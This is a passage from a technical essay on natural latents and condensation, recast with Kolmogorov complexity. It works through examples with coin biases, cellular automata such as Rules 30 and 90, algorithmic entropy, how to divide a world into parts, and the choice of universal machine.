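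For the eight glasses, a top latent of 30,000 bits contributes to every glass, three type latents of 50,000 bits each contribute to the glasses of their type, and each glass has its own bottom latent of 1,000,000 bits. To describe two glasses of the same type, we read 2,080,000 bits. For two glasses of different types, we also read a second type latent, which brings the total to 2,130,000 bits. Each total is about the length of the shortest program for the pair. So condensation finds the types without first moving the common features into background knowledge, a step that the account with natural latents needed.

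A latent is "above" another if it contributes to all the same observations and at least one more. Anyone who reads the lower latent also reads the higher one, so the lower latent can rely on it, as a notebook on fluid mechanics can assume that the clerk has the one on differential equations. The conditioned score of a set of observations A is therefore

Σ K(yⱼ | latents above yⱼ),

where the sum covers every latent yⱼ that contributes to something in A. Eisenstat's paper has entropies in place of complexities. The score can't be noticeably smaller than the complexity of the observations in A, because the latents we read are enough to print them.

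We can exceed this minimum in two ways. If we move all three type latents into the top latent, we read 100,000 unnecessary bits about the other two types when answering a question about one glass. If we instead copy the type information into each glass's bottom latent, we read only the minimum for a question about one glass, but for a question about two glasses of the same type we read the same 50,000 bits twice. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) proves for random variables that these are the only sources of excess. The excess is exactly the information in the latents we read that the chosen observations don't determine, plus the dependence among those latents that the latents above them don't explain. Both quantities are linear combinations of entropies, so the result should also hold for strings, with logarithmic slack.

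### What two good condensations have in common

Eisenstat calls a condensation perfect when every set of questions requires exactly the minimum amount of information. His objectivity theorem concerns two people, Alice and Bob, who condense the same random variables. If both condensations are perfect, the bundle made up of one of Alice's latents and all the latents above it is a function of Bob's bundle for the same observations, and vice versa. If the condensations are only nearly perfect, some information may be in neighbouring latents instead, so the theorem compares slightly larger bundles and bounds the remaining uncertainty.

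The theorem matches bundles because a lower latent may be unreadable without the ones above it. Bob could encrypt his vodka latent with digits from his top latent. The encrypted latent by itself might share no information with Alice's, but Bob's two latents together still contain everything in hers.

The agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of the objectivity theorem. To turn a natural latent over some observations into a condensation, we use it as the top latent, put the observations at the bottom, and leave every other latent empty. The objectivity theorem then implies that any two natural latents determine each other. Like the agreement theorem, the published objectivity theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have the same probability distribution over the observations.

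According to Demski, Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective and would prefer one in which agents share concepts but no way of representing the world is universally correct. But Demski points out that the mathematics doesn't reflect this preference, because it gives conditions under which there is one correct set of latents, up to translation. The mathematics does leave the choice of questions open. Eisenstat avoids the term "observable variables" because dividing our observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame.

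A perfect condensation doesn't always exist. The random point on a random line has none. If Alice puts the line in the top latent and the point's remaining coordinate below it, a question about the point alone takes 3,000 bits instead of 2,000. If Bob puts the point on top instead, a question about the line alone takes more bits than it should. Neither can answer every question with the fewest possible bits, because that would require a 1,000-bit string that both objects contain, and there isn't one. The objectivity theorem doesn't help here, since it applies only to people who have already found a good condensation.

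### Two red squares and a latent string model

Perfect condensation also requires that we can recover each latent from any single observation it contributes to. This requirement is too strong when the observations are small. Jeremy Gillen, who has worked out much of the string version, illustrates the problem with a picture in his notes *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*.

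The picture shows two red squares on a black background. Each observation is one pixel, given as a colour and a location. The location label makes the program keep track of which pixel it is printing, even when parts of the description are missing. A top program combines the parts of the description and can look up further strings in a list. Ideally, the list has a string for the concept "red square", one for each particular square, and one for the background colour.

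To score a set of pixels, we delete as many strings from the list as we can while the program still prints those pixels correctly, then add up the lengths of the strings that remain. We allow wrong colours elsewhere because a program that had to print only the chosen pixels would be longer. All the pixels of one square need the top program, the string for "red square" and the string for that particular square, which is close to the shortest description of those pixels. A single red pixel needs the same three strings, which is far more than it takes to state one colour. We can work out where the square's edges are from a reasonable sample of its pixels, but not from one pixel.

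The picture helps show where each piece of information belongs, but its strings are too short for a theorem with logarithmic slack. In a million-pixel image, a square's position takes only about 20 bits.

In a later sketch from 2026, Gillen defines a latent string model, which consists of observations, latent strings and a Turing machine. Given all the latents, the machine prints every observation, then a table showing which observations each latent contributes to. One latent has to contribute to every observation.

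The machine must also work with only some of the latents, as long as the selection is upward closed, meaning it includes everything above each of its latents. The machine then prints an observation correctly if the selection contains every latent that contributes to that observation. The table must be correct for the latents supplied, but it may overestimate how many observations the missing latents affect. Someone with part of the description can therefore tell which printed observations to trust.

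The model is an almost perfect condensation if it meets two conditions to within ε bits, and Gillen adds a third for the comparison of two models:

- **Reconstruction:** given the latents above it, a short program can recover a latent from any set that contains more than a fixed fraction of the observations it contributes to.
- **Markov:** if U and V are upward-closed sets of latents, then I(U:V|U∩V) ≤ ε. In other words, they share only what is in the latents they have in common.
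- **Well-separatedness:** any two latents contribute to clearly different sets of observations.

Reconstruction requires that a latent be recoverable from a large enough sample, rather than from any single observation. The earlier example of secret sharing, with shares a, a + s and a + 2s of a secret s, showed that this weaker requirement needs a further restriction, which the Markov condition provides. If s is the top latent and each share has its own bottom latent, the bottom latents still determine one another once s is known, so the Markov condition fails. A latent that contains both a and s satisfies the Markov condition, because the shares have nothing else in common once it is known. It also satisfies reconstruction, because any two shares are enough to recover it.

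These conditions don't mention how much we read to answer a question, but *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* connects the two for random variables. If we can answer every question by reading close to the minimum, the reconstruction and Markov conditions hold. The reverse needs a stronger form of reconstruction, because the ordinary condition doesn't require a single pixel to reveal the square, but a question about that pixel still makes us read the square's latent.

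### How one model's latents determine the other's

Suppose that Alice and Bob both have such models of the eight glasses, and let w be Alice's latent for vodka, which contributes to x₁, x₂, x₅ and x₇. To simplify, suppose that any one of these glasses is enough to recover w. Let U be the set of Bob's latents that contribute to x₁, and V the set that contribute to x₂. Bob can print x₁ from U and recover w from it, and he can do the same with V and x₂. The inequality that proved the theorem for natural latents then gives, up to logarithmic slack,

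K(w|U∩V) ≤ K(w|U) + K(w|V) + I(U:V|U∩V).

All three terms on the right are small, the last because of the Markov condition. So a short program can compute w from Bob's latents that contribute to both x₁ and x₂. If we intersect this set with the latents that contribute to x₅, and then with those that contribute to x₇, only Bob's latent for vodka and his top latent remain, because only they contribute to all four glasses. Each intersection adds a little to the error. Exchanging the roles of Alice and Bob gives the other direction.

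Gillen's proofs use patches of many observations instead of single glasses. He chooses each patch outside the reach of one of the latents he wants to discard. Well-separatedness ensures that the patch still has enough observations to reconstruct w. The error in one of his bounds has a factor of 5, which he expects to grow with the number of lower-level latents.

Every merge also adds logarithmic slack. Conditioning on shortest programs would reduce this to a constant, but then the latents would have to be maximally compressed, or their compressed lengths known. Gillen prefers to accept the slack so that the result also covers rougher models. Another suggestion is to define the conditional complexity of x given y as K(x,y) − K(y). The chain rule then holds exactly, and the logarithmic slack enters only once, when the final result is translated back into program lengths.

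The string version is less settled than the published theorem for random variables. Gillen has worked through two arrangements of latents, but not the general case. Eisenstat claims that two well-separated, almost perfect condensations should have latents that correspond one to one. Gillen suspects this needs an extra axiom, for example that every latent is necessary. He is fairly sure the result will hold, but he hasn't worked out a full proof. Eisenstat says he can prove theorems of this kind and has given an informal argument for random variables. He has also announced a post on the string version, which he calls Kolmogorov condensation.

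Even if the general theorem is true, it may cover few natural cases. Eisenstat's example is a tree in a visual scene, with one latent for the tree's overall position and shape and another for a single branch. To separate the two latents, we must be able to recover the tree's shape without looking at the branch. But if the branch is a large part of the tree, a sample that leaves it out won't give a good idea of the shape.

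A random walk, in which a marker moves one step left or right at each moment, raises a similar problem. We could describe it by first giving its position at the halfway point, then at points near the middle of each half, and so on. Someone else could choose slightly different cutting points. Both descriptions satisfy the Markov condition exactly, but their latents are positions at different times, so they don't match one to one. Eisenstat expects only that each latent in one description is nearly determined by a few latents in the other. This weaker kind of objectivity might be the most we can get in physical systems without a natural separation of scales.

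### A coin with a bias too small to record

A biased coin exposes a different weakness, which the probabilistic version doesn't have. Suppose each flip is a separate observation. In the probabilistic version, the coin's bias is the obvious top latent, because knowing it reduces the entropy of every flip. If heads has probability 0.99999, one flip has only about 0.0002 bits of entropy, and a million flips have about 180.

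In the string version, each flip needs a bottom latent that records whether it landed heads or tails. That takes at least one bit, however biased the coin is, so a million flips take a million bits with or without a latent for the bias. As Demski points out, adding that latent gains nothing. The description therefore leaves out the bias, which is the most important fact about the coin.

If we leave the bottom latent blank for heads and write something only for tails, the blanks themselves carry information, because the program needs a record of which entries are blank. Gillen's notes account for this information by counting a record of the lengths of all the strings as part of the top program.

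His example is a string in which 70% of the digits are 1s. A million such digits have a shortest description of about 881,000 bits, but describing each digit with a separate string takes at least 1,000,000 bits. The model can either leave out the 70% bias, which wastes about 119,000 bits, or describe the digits in groups.

Even grouping the digits in pairs saves space. If we write 0 for the pair 11, 10 for 10, 110 for 01 and 111 for 00, the average is 1.81 bits per pair instead of 2. This saves about 95,000 bits over the whole record, and the bias is now worth stating because it determines which pair should get the shortest code. With groups of 1,000 digits, we can save nearly all of the 119,000 bits, but we then have to read a whole group of nearly 900 bits to answer a question about one digit. Demski notes that the best grouping depends heavily on which questions people ask together. This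 undermines one attraction of condensation, which is that in the ideal case the same latents are best for every set of questions.

The probabilistic version has a milder form of this problem. Anyone who asks about a single flip must also read the bias, but one flip gives very little information about it. In the similar case of a die, Wentworth and Lorell observe that any 999 of 1,000 rolls give about the same estimate of the bias. So the bias passes a reconstruction test that uses large samples but fails one that uses single rolls.

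In a million flips, the frequency of heads typically differs from the coin's true bias by about 0.0005. Further decimals of the bias don't help to describe the record, so the useful part of the latent is about 10 bits long, or half the logarithm of the number of flips. The slack in the theorems is some multiple of the logarithm of the record's complexity, and that logarithm is about 20 here. The bias is therefore shorter than the slack, so the theorems guarantee nothing about it, as with the temperature of a gas.

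More flips don't help, because with a trillion flips the bias takes 20 bits to describe, but the logarithm in the slack has also doubled, to about 40. Grouping the flips restores the reason for positing a bias, but the bias's description is still too short for the theorem to apply.

I don't think this means that agents could disagree much about the coin. A 10-bit latent that saves 119,000 bits is very hard to replace with a different one. If 70% of the digits are 1s and Bob encodes them as if 60% were, his description is about 31,000 bits too long. If we allow him only 300 bits more than the minimum, the figure he uses must be within about one percentage point of 70%. This argument assumes that he uses a single fixed bias to encode every digit, whereas the objectivity theorem is supposed to work for any form of description. But it shows that a limit on total length can tightly constrain a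 latent even if the latent is much shorter than the slack.

### Whether the repairs bring a distribution back

In 2026, Demski proposed fixing this by letting different symbols count as different numbers of bits. A handwritten "1" takes less effort than an "8", so a sensible writer would use it for something common. To prevent every symbol from counting as very few bits, we give each symbol a positive share of a fixed total of 1, and a symbol with share p counts as log 1/p bits. Three equally common kinds of weather can then have one symbol each, at about 1.58 bits, which no code made of whole bits can do for a single day. For the coin with a 0.99999 chance of heads, heads takes about 0.00001 bits and tails about 17. Demski isn't sure how best to work this into a full theory.

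Gillen's notes describe a related approach, which they attribute to Eisenstat as possibly unfinished work. The top latent generates a probability distribution over the other latents, and each of those takes log 1/p bits, where p is its probability in that distribution. The original scheme is a special case, because a top program that records only the lengths of the other strings in effect treats all strings of each length as equally likely. For the string with 70% 1s, a 1 now takes about 0.51 bits and a 0 about 1.74. The whole record takes 881,000 bits plus the top latent, and we can still ask about individual digits. Gillen finds this cleaner in theory but harder to use, because it is difficult to guess from an example which programs would score well. He also thinks the extra machinery is usually unnecessary, since most useful concepts are longer than a bit.

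Both repairs use numbers that behave like probabilities. Is this the observer's distribution again, which the move to strings was supposed to remove?

For the record as a whole, I think the distribution is only a code. It is part of the top latent, which has a length like any other string, and the record determines whether including the distribution shortens the total description. Stating the 70% takes about 10 bits and saves 119,000. An observer's conviction that the coin is fair doesn't make that description longer, and nobody has to believe that the coin could have landed differently.

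The point mass, which made every summary trivially natural in Shannon's theory, shows the difference most clearly. Here, a top latent could also give probability 1 to the actual flips, and every bottom latent would then need no bits. But the top latent would have to contain the whole record, which takes 881,000 bits, and we would have to read all of it to answer a question about one flip. *Condensation* makes the same point about a prize for compressing Wikipedia. If the text is known in advance, the best code in Shannon's sense compresses it to nothing, but the decompression program has to contain the text, and algorithmic information theory counts that program's length.

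The answer is less clear for a question about one flip, because no string is 0.51 bits long. Arithmetic coding can turn the fractional lengths in a long record into a string with only a bit or two of overhead, but it mixes many flips together, which condensation was meant to avoid. The fractional length assigned to a single flip is therefore an accounting rule. It also depends on an outcome that didn't happen, because the code can use fewer bits for heads only by using more for tails.

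Grouping flips avoids fractional description lengths, since a group of 1,000 flips has an actual shortest description that doesn't refer to any alternatives. But then we need a way to choose the groups, and nothing in a run of identical coin flips favors one dividing point over another.

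## One deterministic world written as strings: encoding, parts and initial conditions

Natural latents and condensation both start from a list of strings, such as eight glasses or a run of coin flips. A deterministic world has a single history, so someone has to write that history in digits and decide where to split it into strings.

A cellular automaton is about the simplest world on which to try this. It consists of a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule gives each cell a new value that depends only on the cell and its two neighbours. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1. Under Rule 30, a cell whose left neighbour is 0 becomes 1 if it or its right neighbour is 1, and a cell whose left neighbour is 1 becomes 1 only if both it and its right neighbour are 0. There are 256 such rules, so specifying one takes eight bits. The rule and the first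 row determine the whole history.

### How many digits to record

The cells of an automaton are already digits, but in classical physics a molecule's position is a real number, and no finite string contains all its digits. A standard remedy, described by Ebtekar and Hutter (2023) in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, is to truncate every position and momentum. This divides the space of possible states into tiny cubes, and the string records which cube the world is in.

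The cut-off can affect how much two regions share. Suppose two instruments contain the same physical quantity, whose binary digits follow no pattern. They share 1,000 bits if we keep 1,000 digits from each, but only 20 if we keep 20. If the instruments agree on only the first 30 digits and the later ones are unrelated, keeping more than 30 makes both strings longer without adding to what they share. The observer's choice of precision therefore stops affecting redundancy once it includes all the digits on which the regions agree.

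Truncation also interferes with determinism. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth described a chaotic system whose state is a single number. The first 10 binary digits at one step depend on the first 11 digits one step earlier, the first 12 two steps earlier, and the first 110 a hundred steps earlier. Someone who records only 10 digits at each step can't compute the next record from the last one, because every step brings in a digit that the earlier record left out. The truncated history looks as if a random law produced it, unless the omitted digits have a pattern.

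Once we have fixed the digits, the notation for each region hardly matters. Suppose a short program converts one region's string into another format, and a second short program converts it back. By the data-processing inequality, applied in both directions, the information this region shares with any other can change only by about the length of the two programs. Reversing the digits, for example, changes the shared information by at most a constant.

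Unlike these conversions, shifting the grid can require up to one extra bit per number, because a molecule near the edge of an old interval may fall into either of two new ones. For a gas with 10²² molecules, the total is far from constant. These extra bits affect redundancy only if they are related across regions.

We could also use much larger cells. According to Ebtekar and Hutter, Péter Gács works mainly with cells that correspond to measured values of temperature, pressure and chemical composition. This is reasonable in thermodynamics, but it would be circular here, because the strings would already consist of the summaries that the natural abstraction hypothesis is supposed to explain. The fine grid avoids this because we don't have to choose the summaries in advance.

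### Whole moments and separate regions

A program can compute the row at time t from the first row, the rule and t. If t is about a million, this takes about 40 bits plus a constant for the simulator. If the rule is reversible, a similar program can compute the first row from the later one. Complete rows at different times then contain almost the same information. This makes the first row a natural latent over any small set of these rows, because a short program can recover it from each of them, and the rows share no further information once it is known. But the first row is as long as a complete description of the world, so it isn't a summary.

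Rule 30 is not reversible, since a row of all 0s and a row of all 1s both lead to a row of all 0s. But for any two complete rows, the later one is still a natural latent. A short program computes it from either row, and once it is known, the two rows can't share any further information. Again the latent is the complete state of the world at one moment, and only local parts can have a natural latent that leaves most of the world out.

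Influence in these automata travels at most one cell per step, so a region at time t depends only on first-row cells within t places of it. If two such regions are separated by a gap of g cells, at most 2t − g initial cells influence both, and none do if g is larger than 2t. If the first row is incompressible, these common cells mediate between the regions, which can therefore share at most about 2t − g bits.

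Rule 90 can reach this limit, for example from a first row that contains an incompressible block r of 100,000 cells and 0s everywhere else. When the number of steps t is a power of two, a cell is 1 after t steps if exactly one of the two cells t places to its left and right was 1 in the first row. After 2¹⁷ = 131,072 steps, the row therefore contains two complete copies of r, with 162,144 zeros between them. The regions that hold the copies share 100,000 bits, which equals 2t − g, and r is a natural latent over them.

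If the cells around r were also incompressible, these two regions would share nothing. Each would contain r combined digit by digit with a different random string, like two copies of a message encrypted with separate keys as long as the message. This case would have no natural latent, even though the rule and the block are the same as in the first case.

### A world with a short description

Suppose we start Rule 30 from a single 1 in a row of 0s. The pattern spreads by one cell on each side per step, and much of it looks as irregular as a record of coin tosses. After a million steps, we take a region of 500,000 cells from an irregular part of the row. A record of 500,000 coin tosses would take about 500,000 bits to describe. This region takes only about 100 bits plus a constant, because a program can specify the rule, the starting cell, and the region's time, position and width, then run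 the automaton and print the region.

The same argument works for any deterministic world. If the law and the initial state together take p bits, the complexity of any region is at most

K(region) ≤ p + K(address) + c,

where the address says when and where the region is and how large it is. Two regions can't share more information than either contains, so this is also a limit on their mutual information and on the length of any natural latent over them. In the Rule 30 world, the limit is smaller than the few hundred bits of slack that seemed likely for the agreement theorem. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the abstractions in that world, however rich the pattern looks. An observer with too little computing power to run the automaton might well treat its cells as random, but program length ignores running time.

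According to *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law* (Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf, 2015), the physicist Wojciech Zurek showed that the complexity of such a system grows only logarithmically with time, up to the time scale on which the system returns to its starting state. *Causality* (2016) suggests using this limit to distinguish determinism from indeterminism, since complexity can't grow any faster under a deterministic machine.

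Ebtekar and Hutter calculate that any duration up to the age of the universe, measured in Planck times, can be specified in fewer than 219 bits, plus a constant. If our universe were deterministic and had a simple law and a simple initial state, a full description of it today would be only about 219 bits longer than a description of its beginning. Describing one region would take several hundred more bits to specify its position. A human genome takes about six billion bits to write out, but in such a universe any two genomes would share at most p plus about a thousand bits.

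Daniel Filan asked Wentworth whether a low-entropy beginning means one that is easy to encode. A low-entropy initial state can still take many bits to encode. In thermodynamics, low entropy means that the initial state belongs to a relatively small set B of possible states. If B has a simple description, nearly all of its members have a complexity of about log |B|, as Ebtekar and Hutter note. This number can be small compared with today's entropy and still be enormous. The simple-world bound is restrictive only if the exact initial state has a short description, and a low-entropy beginning doesn't imply that.

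### Incompressible data in place of probability

In Shannon's theory, two regions share information only if the observer's distribution allows each more than one possible value. In the Rule 90 world, incompressible initial data replace the distribution. The shared information comes from r, the part of the first row that no short program generates.

The claim that r has a complexity of at least 99,980 bits is only about the actual first row and doesn't refer to any alternatives. But the usual reason for believing such a claim is that fewer than one string in a million has a complexity more than 20 bits below its length. To conclude that r is one of the majority, we have to assume that it is typical, and counting every string of that length equally amounts to a uniform distribution. So the definition of shared information no longer uses probability, but the usual reason for expecting any shared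 information still does.

We also have to specify which set of rows the first row r is typical of. If r is typical of all possible rows, it is incompressible throughout, and the two regions in the example share no information. The row that produced a natural latent is extremely unusual among all rows and is typical only of a much smaller set, the rows that are 0 outside a particular stretch of 100,000 cells. Choosing this set looks a lot like choosing a distribution.

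The difference is that the row itself limits the choice. For any set B that contains a state x,

K(x) ≤ K(B) + log |B| + c,

and we can compare the two sides. If the row has a million cells, the set of all rows gives a description of about 1,000,000 bits, while the smaller set gives one of little more than 100,000. The first set is therefore a poor description of this row, whatever an observer believes. (We can't compute K(x), so we can never be sure that there isn't a still better set.)

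Ebtekar and Hutter give three conditions under which a probability distribution is a good summary of a single state. The distribution must have a short description, most of its samples must be about equally improbable, and the actual state must be one of these typical samples. The Shannon entropy of the distribution then roughly equals the state's complexity. A gas in equilibrium meets all three conditions.

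One of their counterexamples is a robot that secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to drain its battery. The distribution for the battery and its surroundings is an even mixture of the two cases, so estimating the available work from its entropy gives the average, about half a charge's worth. The robot can actually do either a full charge's worth of work or none, and the complexity of the actual state gives the right answer in either case.

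Some strings are not typical of any simple set or distribution. Natural abstraction without probabilities therefore seems to require assuming that our world's initial state is typical of some set with a short description. This is weaker than assuming that the state was drawn from a known distribution, but it is still an assumption about the world and doesn't follow from the definitions.

### Entropy without an ensemble

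Physicists have a similar problem with entropy. They usually define it for an ensemble, a probability distribution over states, but a real system is in only one state. Algorithmic thermodynamics uses program length instead. Charles Bennett proposed that the entropy of a state is its Kolmogorov complexity. For an observer who has made an incomplete measurement, Zurek adds the complexity of the measurement result to the Shannon entropy of whatever the observer still doesn't know, so the entropy depends on what the observer has measured.

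Gács removes this dependence by fixing a division of the possible states into cells. Ebtekar and Hutter adopt his definition, in which a cell x has entropy

S(x) = K(x) + log π(x),

where π(x) is the cell's volume. They prove a second law for it. With probability greater than 1 − δ, the entropy falls over a given period by less than K(period) + log(1/δ), plus a constant. Even with δ set to 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the second term is only 1,000 bits, which is negligible on the scale of ordinary thermodynamics.

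This law still requires a distribution, although the entropy of a state no longer does. Ebtekar and Hutter assume that the cells are Markovian, meaning that whatever happened earlier, the chance of moving from one cell to another is what it would be if the exact state were spread uniformly over the present cell. In a deterministic world, this is an assumption about the digits we truncated, so the theory now assigns probabilities to the omitted digits instead of the recorded ones. The assumption holds exactly in some reversible, deterministic toy systems where only the initial state is random. Ebtekar and Hutter say it is still an open problem to determine when it holds approximately. They also assume a reference machine on which the laws of physics have a short program.

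Janzing and colleagues try to get a second law from an assumption about individual objects instead. They postulate that if whoever prepares the initial state s has no knowledge of the law D, then s and D share no algorithmic information. If D is also one-to-one, the complexity of the state can't decrease by more than a constant. The proof takes one line:

K(s) = K(s|D\*) = K(D(s)|D\*) ≤ K(D(s)), up to a constant.

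The first equality is the postulate, and the second holds because anyone who has the law can compute each state from the other. Rule 30 isn't one-to-one, so this doesn't apply to it directly, but it does apply to a well-known reversible variant, in which we compute each new row with Rule 30 and then flip every cell where the row two steps earlier has a 1.

The example is a grid of cells with all the particles packed into a rectangle in one corner. Describing this state takes little more than the rectangle's height and width. Later, the particles are scattered over the whole grid. The theorem is supposed to explain why gases mix and don't unmix, because going from a complex scattered state to the simple rectangle would require a law that shares information with that scattered state.

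Ebtekar and Hutter accept the theorem but not this interpretation. They prove that under the same assumptions,

0 ≤ K(D(s)) − K(s) ≤ K(D), up to a constant.

Suppose 10,000 particles start packed into a rectangle in the corner of a grid with a million cells. An arbitrary arrangement of them would take about 81,000 bits to describe. But if the law D consists of 1,000 repetitions of a short rule, the scattered state takes perhaps 100 bits to describe, because a program can start from the rectangle and run the rule. The particles look mixed, but the complexity has hardly changed. For it to rise by 81,000 bits, the law itself would have to be about 81,000 bits long. Ebtekar and Hutter conclude that substantial entropy production needs randomness, which in classical physics comes from truncating the state. They add that the random digits can be counted as part of a very long deterministic law,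 in which case independence from the law mostly means independence from those digits.

The objection seems right, and it matters for natural abstraction. A simple initial state shares almost no information with any law, because it contains almost none. The postulate of Janzing and colleagues therefore permits Rule 30 started from one cell, a world with no long natural latents. The postulate rules out certain coincidences between the state and the law, but it doesn't guarantee the incompressible data that redundancy requires.

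### The same world in different parts

Redundancy depends on how we divide the world into regions, which we have so far taken as given. Suppose a world consists of two regions, x and y, both equal to the same incompressible n-bit string r. They share n bits, and r is their natural latent. Now we write the same world as the pair (x⊕y, y), where x⊕y has a 1 wherever x and y differ and a 0 elsewhere. This loses no information, because (x⊕y)⊕y = x. But x⊕y is a string of n zeros, so the new parts share almost nothing and have no natural latent of significant length.

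This also works if the regions are only partly alike. In the earlier example, two strings of a million bits shared a block of 200,000 bits. If we replace x with x⊕y, the shared block becomes all zeros, and the remaining 800,000 bits are unrelated to y. The complexity of the whole world is 1,800,000 bits under either division, but the sum of the complexities of the parts falls from 2,000,000 to 1,800,000.

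Re-encoding each part by itself was harmless, but this re-encoding mixes the two parts. Kolmogorov complexity gives no reason to prefer the first division, since a short program converts either division into the other. The algorithmic Markov condition doesn't help choose between them either, because it takes the list of objects as given.

Physics might give a reason to prefer the original division. Under Rule 30, the next state of x depends only on x, except at the edges of the region. The next state of x⊕y depends on the digits of y at every position, because the OR in the rule gives different results for different pairs of cells with the same difference. The original parts therefore interact only at their edges, while the new ones interact everywhere. An agent trying to predict one part while ignoring the other would have good reason to use the original parts.

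This doesn't work for every law. Under Rule 90, x⊕y also evolves by Rule 90, independently of y except at the edges. Both divisions therefore minimize interactions, but only the original one has a natural latent. Similarly, we can describe small vibrations of a guitar string by the displacement of each point or by the strength of each overtone, and the overtones don't affect one another. For linear laws like these, there is a serious alternative to dividing the world by location. Most interactions around us are not linear, so the case for dividing by location is stronger in practice than these examples suggest.

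Even where locality determines which cells are close together, it doesn't determine where a region should end. Suppose a boundary in the Rule 90 world cuts the left copy of r in half. The left region then shares 50,000 bits with the region around the right copy, and the natural latent is half of r. If one region contains only the first half of r and the other only the second half, they share nothing.

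Distance can also mean several things. In one example from *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, it is the number of steps between two samples in a random simulation, which are roughly independent if they are far enough apart. In a summary of the natural abstraction hypothesis, Wentworth writes that "we can pick the chunks so that the summaries are low-dimensional". This implies only that good divisions exist, not that the world singles one out. The agreement theorem covers only agents who pick the same chunks.

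### Deriving the parts instead of assuming them

In December 2025, Daniel C, a master's student in applied mathematics, tried to derive the parts with the method of *Abstraction as a Generalization of Algorithmic Markov*, which is used to find functions that different world models share. The complexities of all the functions, shared and separate, must add up to the joint complexity of the models. For example, two people might form beliefs about strawberries in the same way and then draw different conclusions. If each person's model takes 1,000,000 bits and the two together take 1,400,000, the models could consist of a shared function of 600,000 bits, which would be the concept they have in common, followed by two separate functions of 400,000 bits each.

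The advantage is that nobody has to divide the world into strawberries and tables first. But the method still starts from a list, now of models, and assumes that those models receive comparable observations. Comparing only two models can separate what they share from what they don't, but it can't divide the shared 600,000 bits any further. If the shared part includes both strawberries and tables, we need a third model that contains only one of them to tell them apart. The resulting concepts therefore depend on which models we include.

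Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, starts instead from a single agent's total experience, written as one string I. A set of strings forms a "determination" if a short program can recover each of them from all the others. To divide the experience into parts A and B, we look for a determination that consists of I, A and B. Many divisions qualify, so Hu ranks them by their excess information,

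Δ = K(A) + K(B) − K(I).

This is the number of bits we waste by describing the parts separately. It equals the information A and B share plus any information in them that wasn't in I, up to a logarithmic term. A division is natural if this excess is small.

For the two strings with a common block, the re-encoded division scores better on this criterion. The original parts x and y have an excess of 200,000 bits, while x⊕y and y have an excess of about zero. Hu's measure counts as excess exactly the shared information that a natural latent needs. The two ideas are compatible if we treat Hu's parts as the latents rather than the observables. Dividing the same experience into the common block and the two unrelated remainders also gives an excess of about zero, and the common block is the natural latent. But the criterion doesn't distinguish this division from the one into x⊕y and y.

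There are usually a great many divisions with a small excess. An incompressible string of a million digits can be cut anywhere with an excess of only a few dozen bits. Hu proves that only finitely many divisions have an excess of at most L bits, but the bound is about 2 to the power L, multiplied by a factor that depends on the slack. The trivial division, with all of I in one part and nothing in the other, always qualifies. Hu's answer is that every part must come with a practical method of compression, and that parts compete for each piece of experience with limited computation. A part that contains everything will then lose some of it to a part that compresses it better. This answer relies on limits to computation, which the definition of K leaves out.

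The competition also determines the boundaries between parts. A patch of experience that could join either of two parts goes to the one that gives it the shorter description, with an adjustment for how complicated the boundary becomes. In the Rule 90 world, suppose one part contains the left copy of r, the other contains only zeros, and the right copy could join either. Describing the right copy takes a few bits given the first part and 100,000 given the second, so both copies end up in the same part despite the long gap between them. This suits a general concept such as "avocado", which has to cover fruit in different places, but it won't produce the separate regions that the definition of redundancy starts from.

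Hu picks out one division among many by adding "grounds", short strings that anchor each part. For example, if two people watch the same video of a cat and one points to the cat in the first frame, the other can follow it through the rest of the video, provided that both use the same procedure for extending the example. Hu proves that the excess of the resulting division can't be noticeably larger than the total complexity of the grounds, so a division picked out by 50 bits of grounds wastes at most about 50 bits, apart from slack. This limits how artificial a concept can be if people can learn it from a brief hint, but the person pointing still chooses whether the hint is about the cat or the sofa.

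## The choice of universal machine, and whether it is a choice of prior

Every bit count so far assumes one reference machine, and the definitions of mediation and redundancy give no numbers until that machine is chosen. The usual defence is that the choice hardly matters because, by the invariance theorem, the complexity of a string can differ between two universal machines by at most a constant. How well this defence works for natural latents depends on the size of the constant.

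### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be two universal machines, and let K_U(x) and K_V(x) be the complexity of x on each. Because U is universal, some string makes it behave like V, so that U treats whatever comes next as a program for V. Such a string is an interpreter for V on U, and K_U(V) is the length of the shortest one. The theorem is

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + K_U(V).

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, proves that the complexities of a string x on two universal machines U and V differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x. The shortest interpreter for V on U, followed by the shortest program for x on V, makes U imitate V and print x. This combined program has K_U(V) + K_V(x) bits, so the shortest program for x on U can't be longer than that. Swapping U and V gives the limit in the other direction, so the constant is the length of the longer interpreter.

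The algorithmic mutual information of x and y is I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y). If two universal machines can each simulate the other with an interpreter of at most c bits, switching machines changes each of the three complexities by at most c bits, and therefore changes I(x:y) by at most 3c bits.

For real programming languages, c could be large. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the example of a compiler, written in LISP, that translates any Java program into LISP. Complexity in LISP therefore exceeds complexity in Java by at most twice the compiler's length. The doubling comes from a crude way to make the compiler self-delimiting, and a better encoding removes almost all of it, but a 50-kilobyte compiler is still 400,000 bits long. The block S in our running example has 200,000 bits, and the latents for drinks had 50,000, so a constant of this size would guarantee nothing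 about either.

The theorem requires only the shortest interpreter, though, whereas a practical compiler also contains error messages and code that makes programs run faster. We can make a rough estimate for small machines. A Turing machine follows a table that gives, for each internal state and each symbol it might read, the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move. With 20 states and 4 symbols, the table has 80 entries, each with 160 possible actions, so it takes about 590 bits to specify. Any machine that already has a simulator for such tables can therefore simulate this one with about 590 extra bits of program.

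The constant is also only an upper limit on how much a string's complexity can differ between two languages. Every language has few short programs, so most million-bit strings have a complexity of about a million in both LISP and Java, even if the compilers are much longer than the strings.

### A machine with a string in its library

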